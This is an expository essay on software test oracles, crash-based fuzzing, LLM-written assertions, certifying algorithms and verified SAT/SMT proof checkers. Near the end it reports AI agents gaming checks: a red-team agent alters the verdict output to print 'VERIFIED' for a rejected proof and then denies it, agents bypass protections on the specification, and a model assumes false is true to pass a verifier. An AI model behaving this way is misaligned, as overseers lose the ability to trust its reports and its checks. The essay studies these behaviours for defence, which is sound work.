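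The researchers reported 29 issues, nearly all of them crashes. VerCors crashed on a name made up only of underscores, on an empty list of options, and on the power operator described in its own documentation. It also crashed on a function called "func_2147483648", because it tried to store the digits at the end as a number, which was one more than the maximum it could hold. Testers and code reviewers would probably have missed some of these.

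The researchers still had to decide what counted as a crash. VerCors does not support unions, a feature of the C language. If it had given a clear error message about this, the researchers would have ignored it as a known limitation. But it stopped with an internal error, so they counted it as a bug.

Tests of other verifiers found less. The researchers found three issues in VeriFast, two of which were new, and one bug in Viper that was already known. They found nothing in Dafny, perhaps because other teams had already tested it thoroughly.

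Nauta and colleagues say that they were not looking for wrong verdicts. They switched Viper off when they compared the generators, so VerCors never reached the proof stage. AValAnCHE can show that VerCors is fragile, but it provides almost no evidence about whether VerCors's proofs are correct.

A wrong proof is a more serious fault in a verifier than a crash. If VerCors crashes, its users lose time and may give up on the tool, but they know they have no proof. If it wrongly reports "proved", they may stop looking for the fault it missed. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, gives the example of Astrée, an analyser used to verify that the flight-control software of two Airbus models was free of run-time errors. If Astrée had missed one, the engineers would have had false assurance about the aircraft's software.

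*Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar that debated faults in such tools. Donaldson is not fully convinced that these faults are very dangerous in practice. A false proof does harm only if the program has the fault that the proof rules out and no other test catches it. That is a reason to worry less about false proofs in general, but not to rank them below crashes.

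A crash can prevent a wrong verdict. In one of the reported issues, VerCors should have explained to the user that a program changed a value without permission. Instead, an assertion in VerCors failed and the tool crashed. The user got no useful explanation, but VerCors did not falsely verify the program.

### Soundness bugs in the Rust compiler

Research on the programming language Rust shows how much a search for crashes can miss. Rust's compiler has a type checker that looks for violations of the language's rules before the compiler translates a program. Many of these rules exist to prevent memory errors. The type checker is in effect a verifier, and it has a soundness bug if it accepts a program that it should reject.

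*Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) studied 30 reports of such bugs from 2022 to 2025. Eleven of the bugs could lead to memory errors. Most of the others were inconsistencies, in which the compiler accepted one program but rejected a nearly identical one.

One of the dangerous bugs involves references, which record where a piece of data is stored. The type checker has to make sure that no reference outlasts its data. A programmer can get around this by using a function through a pointer, because the checker then no longer enforces one of the function's conditions. This lets the program treat a temporary reference as permanent and keep using it after the data is gone. The bug, first reported in 2015, was still in the release that Sim and colleagues tested.

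On average, 1,291 days passed between the release that introduced a bug and the first report of it. The longest gap was 3,552 days, or almost ten years. These bugs tend to appear only with unusual combinations of features, and nothing visibly goes wrong when the compiler accepts the program.

*An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (2025) lists seven tools for testing the compiler. One of them, ICEMaker, had reported 873 bugs, and the other six had reported 109 in total. The study also collected 301 compiler bugs, 22 of which were soundness bugs. According to Sim and colleagues, the study showed that the existing tools had exposed crashes but no soundness bugs.

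This is what one would expect from tools that look for crashes. A crash stops the compiler before it accepts the program, and a soundness bug shows itself only when the compiler does accept it, so one run cannot show both. Sim and colleagues had excluded 181 reports of compiler crashes from their study, and only one of these also carried the label "unsound". (Developers do not label every soundness bug, so there may have been a few more.)

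One of the seven tools, RustSmith, compares different versions of the compiler instead of relying on crashes. But most of the soundness bugs were present in many versions, so those versions gave the same wrong verdict.

Implicit oracles can still help if testers apply them to the program the compiler accepted. Ordinary Rust code should never cause a memory error, so if an accepted program causes one, the type checker was wrong to accept it. Sim and colleagues ran the code from the 11 dangerous reports with AddressSanitizer and with Miri, which runs Rust programs and checks for forbidden behaviour. Both tools detected a memory error in all 11 cases.

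This is promising, but the researchers started with code already known to expose the bugs. A fuzzer would first have to generate such a program. The other 19 reports involved no memory error for either tool to detect. In one, the compiler accepted a function that returned an empty list, although it correctly rejected the same function when the list had one item. The empty list contains no references, so nothing can go wrong when the program runs. Finding a bug like that requires a way to check whether the compiler should have accepted the program.

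### What would count as a crash for an interpretability method?

Interpretability methods also have obvious faults that a tester can look for without knowing how the network works. One is a missing value. Suppose a method calculates a component's average response to each breed of dog, but the test images include no borzois. The average for borzois is 0 divided by 0, which the computer records as "not a number". If the method then ranks the breeds, this value may scramble the order without causing a crash. An assertion that every value is a real number would stop the program at the fault, much as a sanitizer does.

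Another is a shape error. Neural networks store their numbers in grids, and a program normally stops if it tries to multiply two grids whose sizes do not fit. But if a grid is square, a researcher can swap its rows and columns by mistake and the program still runs without an error. To expose this, a tester can run the method on a small network whose grids all have different numbers of rows and columns.

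A tester can also run the method twice on the same network and data. If a different component comes out as the most important each time, the user has good reason to distrust both results. Some variation is normal, because many methods use random samples and some processors add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The tester should use the same random choices in both runs and allow for small rounding differences.

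A fluent but wrong explanation passes all three checks. Suppose a method labels a component "borzoi detector", but the component responds to any animal with long white fur. The label is an ordinary phrase with no missing values, and the method may produce it on every run. The label might be correct for a component of another network, so a tester has to examine this network to reject it, for example by showing it pictures of long-haired white cats. A program that gave every component of every network this label would also pass the checks, and its results would be more repeatable than those of many real methods.

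## Can people or language models serve as the oracle?

When no automatic check is adequate, a person has to judge each output. Barr and colleagues call the expense of this work the human oracle cost problem. Checking every line in Weyuker's payroll example would take a clerk about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

Researchers try to reduce the number of judgements a person has to make and the difficulty of each one. A tester can reduce the number by dropping tests that exercise the same code as others. The tester can make a judgement easier by shortening a failing test, as McKeeman's group did with compilers, or by choosing realistic inputs. Someone checking an address form can see at once whether it handled "12 Mill Lane" properly, but may have to look up the rules to decide what it should do with "x%9 ~~".

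### How reliable are human judges?

Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view that human judges can be fully correct, because correctness is whatever a person judges it to be. That view may suit questions of taste, such as whether a page looks attractive, but it doesn't suit a payroll, where the clerk can be wrong.

People make many such mistakes. In the experiment by Staats and colleagues, people misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect invariants, which is no better than chance. Ma and Eisty cite research in which business professionals often missed flaws in AI-generated analyses, even when finding them required no knowledge of programming. This is probably because readers easily agree with a plausible statement unless they have already worked out the right one.

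### Rules inferred from a program's own runs

Suppose a shop's rule is that orders of €50 or more ship free and all others cost €5 to ship. A programmer writes this function:

```
def shipping(order):
    if order > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be "at least 50", so the function wrongly charges €5 for an order of exactly €50.

A tool like Daikon keeps only the properties that no run violates. Suppose it observes the function returning fees of 5, 5 and 0 for orders of €20, €50 and €80. The last run rules out "the fee is always 5", but the tool keeps "the fee is never negative" and "whenever the fee is 0, the order is over 50". The last property restates the fault as a rule. More runs will not remove it, because every run of the faulty function satisfies it. A human reviewer could easily approve it, since it differs from the shop's rule for only one amount.

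Widely used test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop have the same weakness because they record the program's current outputs as the expected ones. The resulting tests can detect when a later release behaves differently, but any fault already in the program counts as correct.

### How a model writes an assertion

A tester typically gives a language model the beginning of a test, which sets up an input and runs the program, and asks it to add an assertion about the result. To choose the expected value, the model may use information beyond the program's runs, such as the code, its comments, separate documentation, variable names, or similar programs in its training data. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches, 75% of which include the program's code in the model's input.

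Researchers have trained machine-learning models as oracles since at least 2002. Fontes and Gay (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, found 22 such studies published through 2020. Just over half of the approaches predicted the expected output, and nearly all learned from labelled examples, such as records of earlier runs. Collecting good examples could take a lot of human work, and many of the researchers tried their methods only on toy programs.

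TOGA, which Elizabeth Dinella and colleagues published in 2022, was an early tool based on a language model. One neural network predicted whether a test should end in an error. If it predicted no error, fixed rules produced several candidate assertions and a second network chose the most plausible. TOGA detected 57 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, including 30 that the other methods missed.

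Later work was less favourable. *Neural-based test oracle generation* reports that, when re-tested on 25 Java systems, TOGA chose the wrong type of oracle 24% of the time. Even when it chose the right type, its confidence was too low to produce an assertion about 62% of the time. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) reports that the original evaluation generated its test inputs from correct versions of the programs, which a tester looking for an unknown bug doesn't have.

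*TOGLL* (2024) introduced a successor to TOGA that uses newer models with extra training for this task. It produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA, but about a quarter of its assertions were false alarms.

### Does the assertion follow the code or the intention?

If a language model writes a test from the faulty shipping function, it will set the expected fee for an order of exactly €50 to 5. The test passes, so the faulty behaviour appears to have been checked. When someone later corrects the comparison, the test fails and makes the corrected function look broken. If the model works from the shop's rule instead, it will set the expected fee to 0, and the test will expose the fault immediately.

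Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how strongly code influences a model's judgement. They took correct assertions from tests of 24 Java projects and showed them to models with either the correct code or a copy containing a small planted fault. The model had to decide whether each assertion was correct. It should have accepted the assertion in both cases, because a fault in the code does not change what the program ought to do. These are the results when the models also saw the documentation and the surrounding code:

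| Model | Correct assertions accepted, with correct code | Correct assertions accepted, with faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. The drop was largest for GPT-5-mini, which had done best with correct code. Codestral's rates were high partly because it tended to accept assertions whether they were right or wrong, including about half of the wrong assertions shown with correct code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain a bug did not eliminate the drop.

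One remedy is to hide the code from the model. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The models first wrote Python programs from task descriptions, and the researchers kept faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in a session that already contained the faulty program or in a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

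Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. Giving a model both the description and the code was not significantly better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not make up the difference either. The tests written from descriptions often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, so their advantage probably came from better expected outputs.

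Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard-to-find ones. A new session also doesn't help if the model misreads the task description every time. A different model may help, but different models share many errors too, as the experiments on independent programs showed.

### Tests that protect a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied the problem in three large Python libraries. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to these libraries and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before each change and the faulty code after it, and had it write tests for the changed lines. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version.

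| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed the fault (failed only on the faulty version) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Confirmed the fault (failed only on the correct version) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with the default settings stopped with an error. The model followed the code and wrote a test that required the error, even though one would expect default settings to work.

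The procedure made this more likely because, as in many commercial and research tools, the model could revise a test to make it pass on the code it had been given. It had up to six revisions, and this process tends to eliminate tests that expose a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap between the first two rows. But keeping every failing test would not have solved the problem, because 86% to 89% of the tests that still failed on the faulty version after all the revisions also failed on the correct one. That is six to eight false alarms for every real detection.

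The researchers also carried each fault, and the test that accepted it, through the project's later changes. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still accepted their fault. In most of the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty code.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger model may recognise more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suggest it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

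### What documentation and common sense add

Supporters of model-written oracles argue that programs come with a great deal of information about what they should do, and that a model can read it far more cheaply than a person can. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) illustrates this with a bug in jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages. A comment says that a function makes a "deep copy" of a list of permitted page elements, which means that later changes to the original should not affect the copy. But the code reused parts of the original, so changes to one appeared in the other. A reader could tell from the comment that this was a mistake, but not from the code alone.

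Bodicoat and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and the code model StarCoder on 36 real Java bugs. For each bug, they took a test that exposed it, removed the assertion and asked the model for a new one. They showed the models faulty code without telling them it was faulty. When the models could see the whole surrounding class (a unit of Java code), 54% of the resulting tests correctly failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. When the models saw only the test, or the test and the method it called, about 40% did.

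More code therefore helped here, although code misled the models in other experiments. The difference may be explained by the fact that a class contains comments, names and related functions as well as the fault. The researchers also supplied inputs known to trigger each bug, so the models only had to predict the correct result. False alarms were still common. Tests failed on the faulty code 71% of the time, and about a quarter of those failing tests did not pass on the corrected code either.

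The names of tests and variables can help a language model judge assertions. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced developers' names in Java tests with ones such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in judging assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. One original test name, "shouldThrowForExistingPath", indicates that the program should report an error if the path already exists.

Ma and Eisty went further and gave five models no code except the name and form of the function to write. The models had to produce oracles for ten real Java bugs from written business requirements. On average, these oracles agreed with the researchers' own reference oracles on 66% to 89% of the test cases, depending on the model. But Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after seeing how developers had fixed the bug, so it described the behaviour that had gone wrong. Requirements written before anyone knows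 about a bug may not cover that behaviour.

In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) report the result that looks best for the models. They removed 13,866 developer-written assertions from tests and asked ten open models to replace them. The developers had written these assertions after the models' training ended. For four projects, the researchers also planted faults and counted how many the tests caught. Tests with assertions from Qwen2.5 32B, one of the best models, caught 43% of the faults on average, compared with 45% for the same tests with the developers' assertions and 19% with no assertions.

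However, the researchers first discarded every generated assertion that failed on the existing code. This would also have removed any assertion that exposed an existing fault, so the 43% measures protection against future faults. The figure is also based on only 79 generated assertions, of which 32 did not compile, 39 passed and 8 failed. A manual check showed that all eight failures, 17% of the assertions that compiled, were false alarms.

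The case for using a language model is therefore strongest when the program already works and the tester wants to protect it from later changes. If the program may already be faulty, the model needs a description of the intended behaviour that does not come from the code. It is then safer to have the model write the tests before giving it any code, and to treat a failing test as a sign of a possible fault instead of revising the test until it passes.

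### False alarms and the people who settle them

A language model given a good task description can still get a test's expected output wrong. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote from task descriptions. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, 89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11% were in the input.

Some assertions are stricter than the specification. If two customers have the same surname, a program that sorts by surname may list either one first, unless the specification defines their order. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) warns that a test expecting a particular order would reject correct programs. Mughal and Bilal found that 11 of the 83 studies they reviewed reported over-strict oracles, while 38 reported assertions that were missing or too weak to catch faults. They caution that these counts may not reflect how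 often the problems occur.

Models can also judge outputs directly. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes a tool for testing systems that look up documents before answering a question. Several models vote on whether each answer is acceptable. Of 382 reported failures, 74 (19%) were false alarms. That figure does not count bad answers the models accepted, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

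A person can settle the doubtful cases if there are few enough of them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests changes before they enter Meta's code. In one version, a model reads the change with its title and summary and lists ways it might go wrong. For each risk, the system creates a faulty copy of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the copy. It then runs the test on the real change. A failure shows that the program now behaves differently, which may be what the engineer intended.

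Automatic judges, some based on fixed rules and others on language models, filtered these failures and cut the human reviewing work by about 70%. The researchers then asked engineers about 41 of the failures to find out whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight turned out to be real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. When a change was intended, engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the report.

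People find it much easier to answer questions like these than to approve a list of inferred rules. The shop's manager might overlook the fault in the rule "whenever the fee is 0, the order is over 50", but can say immediately whether an order of exactly €50 should ship free. If nobody has written the rule down, the model has to get the answer from a person.

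## When can an answer be checked without trusting the program that gave it?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factorising 8,633 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms that it equals 89 × 97. This check works even if the program that found the factors fails on other numbers.

Most of the methods described so far test a program on some inputs, and the tester then has to assume that it behaves similarly on the rest. If checking is fast enough, users can avoid this assumption by checking every answer as the program produces it.

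### Freivalds' check

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications of numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) includes in its survey of answers that users can check. The tester picks a column x of n random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C times x. If the two differ, C is wrong. Because x is a single column, each of the three products takes only n² multiplications of numbers.

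Take A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the program returns [19 22; 43 51]. There are four possible choices of x:

| x | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ |

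At least half of the choices of x expose any wrong product. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some column j. If the other entries of x stay fixed, switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes Dx, so Dx can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the calculation.

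The tester can multiply failure rates here because they draw each x independently, whereas multiplying them for separately written programs was a mistake. The program must return C before the tester draws x, because a programmer who knew that x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without the check detecting it.

Randomness also improves a much older check. To check a multiplication by "casting out nines", which al-Khwarizmi described in a book on algebra, one adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4. Multiplying these gives 12, which reduces to 3, as does 156. But the wrong answer 165 also reduces to 3, and repeating the check will never reveal the error, because the method compares remainders after division by 9 and 165 differs from 156 by 9. A tester who divides by a randomly chosen prime instead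 will catch this error unless the prime is 3. McConnell and colleagues prove that choosing from a large enough range of primes makes the chance of missing any given error as small as the tester likes.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of check into a general theory. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to calculate. A *program checker* for f is a randomised program that receives an input x and a confidence level k. It may run P on x and on other inputs, and it must meet two conditions:

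- If P is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, point out that every computable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. This checker is a perfect pseudo-oracle, but a tester who had a correct program would not need the program being tested. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a useful checker to be much faster than any program that solves the problem. Such a checker cannot repeat the calculation, which also makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

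One checker tests programs for modular exponentiation, the main calculation in RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. The checker picks a random exponent f and tests whether the program's answers satisfy aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ (mod m). This metamorphic relation alone would pass a program that always returned 1. The checker therefore first establishes that the program is right for most exponents, starting with small ones that it can calculate directly and working up. After that, a wrong answer for b will probably break the relation, because the answers for f and b + f are probably right.

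The number of multiplications in this check grows with log log b, while in the fastest known way to calculate the answer it grows with log b. For an exponent b of 2,048 binary digits, log b is about 2,048 and log log b is about 11. The actual reduction is smaller because the checker repeats its tests to reach the required confidence.

### Answers that come with a witness

Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs without modifying them. A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by producing a certificate, or *witness*, with each answer. The checker receives the input x, the answer y and the witness w, and accepts only if w proves that y is right for x.

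Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. An ordinary program only answers yes or no, but a certifying program also supplies a witness, which is evidence that the answer is correct. If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan, which the host can check against the list of quarrels. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. For example, Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second, and Cara must then sit at the first with Ann, with whom she has quarrelled. The same conflict arises in any odd ring.

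To find a witness, the program seats one guest at the first table, everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the second, and so on. If two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table, the program traces both chains of quarrels back to where they meet. The chains and the quarrel between those two people form an odd ring. The host only needs to understand why this ring rules out a seating plan, not how the program found it or that every party without a seating plan contains an odd ring.

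This kind of check is sound but not always complete, as the first section defines those terms, because the checker rejects a correct answer if the program gives an invalid witness for it.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted certifying algorithms after a failure in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs determined whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines, and it wrongly rejected some that could. Users had believed it partly because the underlying algorithm was known to be correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. The later version is about 900 lines long and produces a witness for either answer. Its checkers total 130 lines.

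McConnell and colleagues warn that the checker must test the witness against the original input. Otherwise, a faulty program could change the input and then prove its answer for the changed version. The checker can keep a private copy of the input or detect and prevent changes to it.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A SAT solver takes a list of *clauses*, such as "x or not y", and looks for values of the variables that make them all true. Engineers use SAT solvers to search for faults by writing clauses that describe an input that would break a system. If the solver reports "satisfiable", it also gives a value for each variable, and anyone can check the answer by substituting these values into the clauses. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. Engineers usually hope for this answer, but it comes with nothing to inspect, and checking it by trying every combination of values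 would take more than a quadrillion trials with only 50 variables.

Many solvers can therefore write a *clausal proof*. This is a list of further clauses, each of which the checker can justify from earlier ones. The list ends with the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true. Take these four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A proof that they are unsatisfiable needs two steps:

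| Step | New clause | Hint | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 requires x to be true, and clause 3 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

The checker assumes that the new clause is false and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Proofs in the older DRAT format don't list the clauses needed for this, so the checker has to search for them. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the LRAT format, which lists those clauses in order. Because an LRAT checker doesn't have to search, it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than the solver took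 to find it.

Both formats also let a solver add clauses that do not follow logically from the earlier ones. For instance, it may add the clause "z", where z is a new variable. The original clauses do not imply that z is true, but if they have a solution, they still have one with z set to true. Deleting a clause also never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. So if a series of such steps leads to the empty clause, the original problem had no solution.

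Users still have to trust the checker, the code that reads the clauses, and the compiler and computer used to run them. They also have to trust whoever turned the original question into clauses, because a correct proof doesn't answer that question if the clauses describe a different system.

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that program verifiers do not check the proofs of the solvers they rely on. One reason is that producing proofs slows the solver down. On one set of program-verification problems, the widely used solver z3 solved 99.8% within a minute when it did not produce proofs and 97.7% when it did.

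### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a project in which AI agents built checkers for several kinds of solver and proved them sound. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A human decided what to build and also read the specifications.

For each type of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof. They proved that a simple checker met the specification, and Isabelle turned it into a program. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust and verified it with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. These pairs of checkers cover three kinds of solver:

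- SAT solvers.
- SMT solvers such as z3, which also handle arithmetic and other kinds of mathematics.
- Answer-set solvers, which look for solutions to a set of rules and can report that a solution is the best possible.

The agents also modified z3 and the answer-set solver clingo to produce suitable certificates. SMT problems about fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point numbers have only one checker.

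The agents proved that whenever the fast SAT checker accepts, the input file describes a list of clauses that no assignment satisfies. The theorem covers both the code that reads the file and the code that checks the proof. But it guarantees only soundness, so a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy it. Philipp acknowledges that an agent could have hidden a trigger that makes the checker reject valid proofs, and that only someone reviewing the specification would notice that the specification allows this.

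Verus relies on z3, so a bug in z3 could have led Verus to approve a faulty checker. The agents therefore collected all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 while verifying the three fast checkers and 17 example programs, and checked a certificate for each answer. All of the certificates passed. The checkers that came from Isabelle do not depend on Verus, so this is less circular than it sounds. The checking, including confirming the last step of Verus's translation, took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had taken.

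The answer-set checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 proofs, and the SAT checker accepted all 206, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. The SAT checker was as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor thread. These results show that the approach is practical, but the perfect score on Verus queries is weak evidence about other people's software, because all 20 programs were the project's own. An agent had written eight of them to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed.

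### What humans still had to read

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, but a human had to read only the specifications, which came to about 5,100 lines. The Isabelle definition of a correct SAT verdict takes up just 26 of those. A mistake in the specifications would undermine everything the agents proved from them.

Users must also trust some code that nobody has read or proved correct, including several programs that read input files. They must trust the part of Verus that translates Rust code into logic as well, and Philipp knows of three bugs there that let a false claim pass. Certificates don't catch these bugs, because Verus gives z3 the wrong formula and z3's result for that formula is correct.

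Agents reviewed one another's work. The specification for checking Verus's translation failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own validator had reported complete success each time. Philipp warns that nearly all the agents ran the same model, so their errors may not be independent, and cites the Knight–Leveson experiment.

Philipp also deliberately attacked the system. The SAT checker rejected all five false proofs, but the rules meant to control the agents had six gaps. For example, agents could not edit a protected specification with their usual tools but could change it with an ordinary system command. Tests that checked nothing counted as passes. One attacking agent altered the function that prints the verdict so it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the system stopped every planted attack, but the repairs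 targeted those attacks, so new ones might succeed.

### False proofs and misread problems

The project also found faults in established proof checkers, partly by comparing them with the new ones. For example, the LRAT checker distributed with drat-trim, a standard tool, accepted a "proof" that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" are unsatisfiable, although both are true whenever x₂ is true. The proof had a single step, the empty clause, with no hints.

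A different bug made drat-trim itself read the number 010 as 8, because some programming languages use a leading zero to mark base 8. Given the clauses "x₈" and "not x₀₁₀", it reported a contradiction, even though the clauses are about different variables. A third checker, lrat-trim, also accepted a false proof.

McConnell and colleagues had suggested that checkers could be short and simple enough that every programmer should get them right. These faults are good evidence against relying on that, and for proving the checker correct.

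Even a correct checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built, reads scripts that can make temporary assumptions. Suppose a script assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, then assumes x = 2 and checks whether that is possible. The correct result is "satisfiable", but Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported "unsatisfiable" and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's SAT checker accepted this valid proof.

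Shah and colleagues checked every proof that Sundance produced in their evaluation, and all passed except one, whose check ran out of time. This is strong evidence that Sundance's reasoning was valid, but such a check can pass even if the solver has misread the problem. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid this by reading the original script themselves and rejecting any proof that uses an assumption no longer in force.

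Solvers also gave wrong answers that no valid proof could support. z3 was asked for a set that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. It reported that none exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.

### When nobody trusts the builder

A programmer who wants to pass the tests without doing the work is harder to guard against than one who makes honest mistakes. If the tests for a leap-year function are visible, the programmer can pass them without calculating anything, by storing the expected answer for each tested year and returning "false" for every other year.

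AI agents sometimes do similar things, especially when training rewards them for passing. Philipp cites a model that learned to pass a verifier by adding the assumption that false is true, from which anything can be proved. In AutoVerus, another system in which language models write proofs for Verus, 12% of the proposed proofs were unsafe and had to be rejected.

A certificate makes it much harder for a builder to cheat. The host can check that a seating plan separates everyone who has quarrelled, and a plan that does so solves the problem whether the program worked it out, copied it or guessed. Likewise, users can rely on a proof that a sound checker accepts without deciding whether its author was honest. Partial oracles offer less protection, because a builder who knows which errors they reject can choose a wrong answer that passes.

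This protection disappears if the builder can change the specification, the checker or the code that reports the verdict, as several of Philipp's attacks did. The tester has to keep control of all three. A certificate also covers only the claim it proves, so a program could produce a correct seating plan and still secretly leak the guest list.

### Claims with no known short certificate

A clausal proof can be enormous. McConnell and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no question with short, quickly checkable witnesses for both answers belongs to two classes of problem, NP and coNP. Satisfiability belongs to both only if the classes are identical, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, some unsatisfiable problems have no short proof in any format.

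It is also hard to check a claim that an answer is the best possible. Adding up the cost of an airline schedule does not show that no cheaper schedule exists. For some simpler problems, a short certificate can prove that an answer is the best. Suppose a program must make x + y as large as possible, with x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5, and returns x = 2, y = 1, for a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3. A similar argument exists for every problem of this type that has a best solution, but not always when the answers must be whole numbers, as numbers of aircraft must.

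Some answers seem impossible to check. McConnell and colleagues describe a program that receives ten other programs and guesses at random whether each will ever stop. At least one guess is right with probability 1,023/1,024, but there appears to be no general way to confirm that at least one of them is.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate that it was carried out correctly. These certificates are weaker than ordinary proofs because false ones may exist, although they should be too hard to find. Someone still has to do the full computation, and if the program contains a fault, the certificate shows only that the computer ran the faulty program correctly.

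A certificate also needs a precise claim to prove. A calculation could prove that a forecasting program solved its equations accurately, but not that a river will reach five metres tomorrow.

### Do any interpretability claims have certificates?

Many interpretability claims are not precise enough. To prove that a component detects borzois, one would first need a mathematical definition of a picture of a borzoi. Claims about a network's numbers can be precise, however. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

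- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- output = h₁ − h₂

Since x₁ − x₂ is never more than 1, h₂ always lies between 0 and 1, so removing h₂ never changes the output by more than 1. This is a modest claim about what one component contributes, and anyone can check its certificate, the range of h₂, with simple arithmetic. At least some interpretability claims therefore have short certificates.

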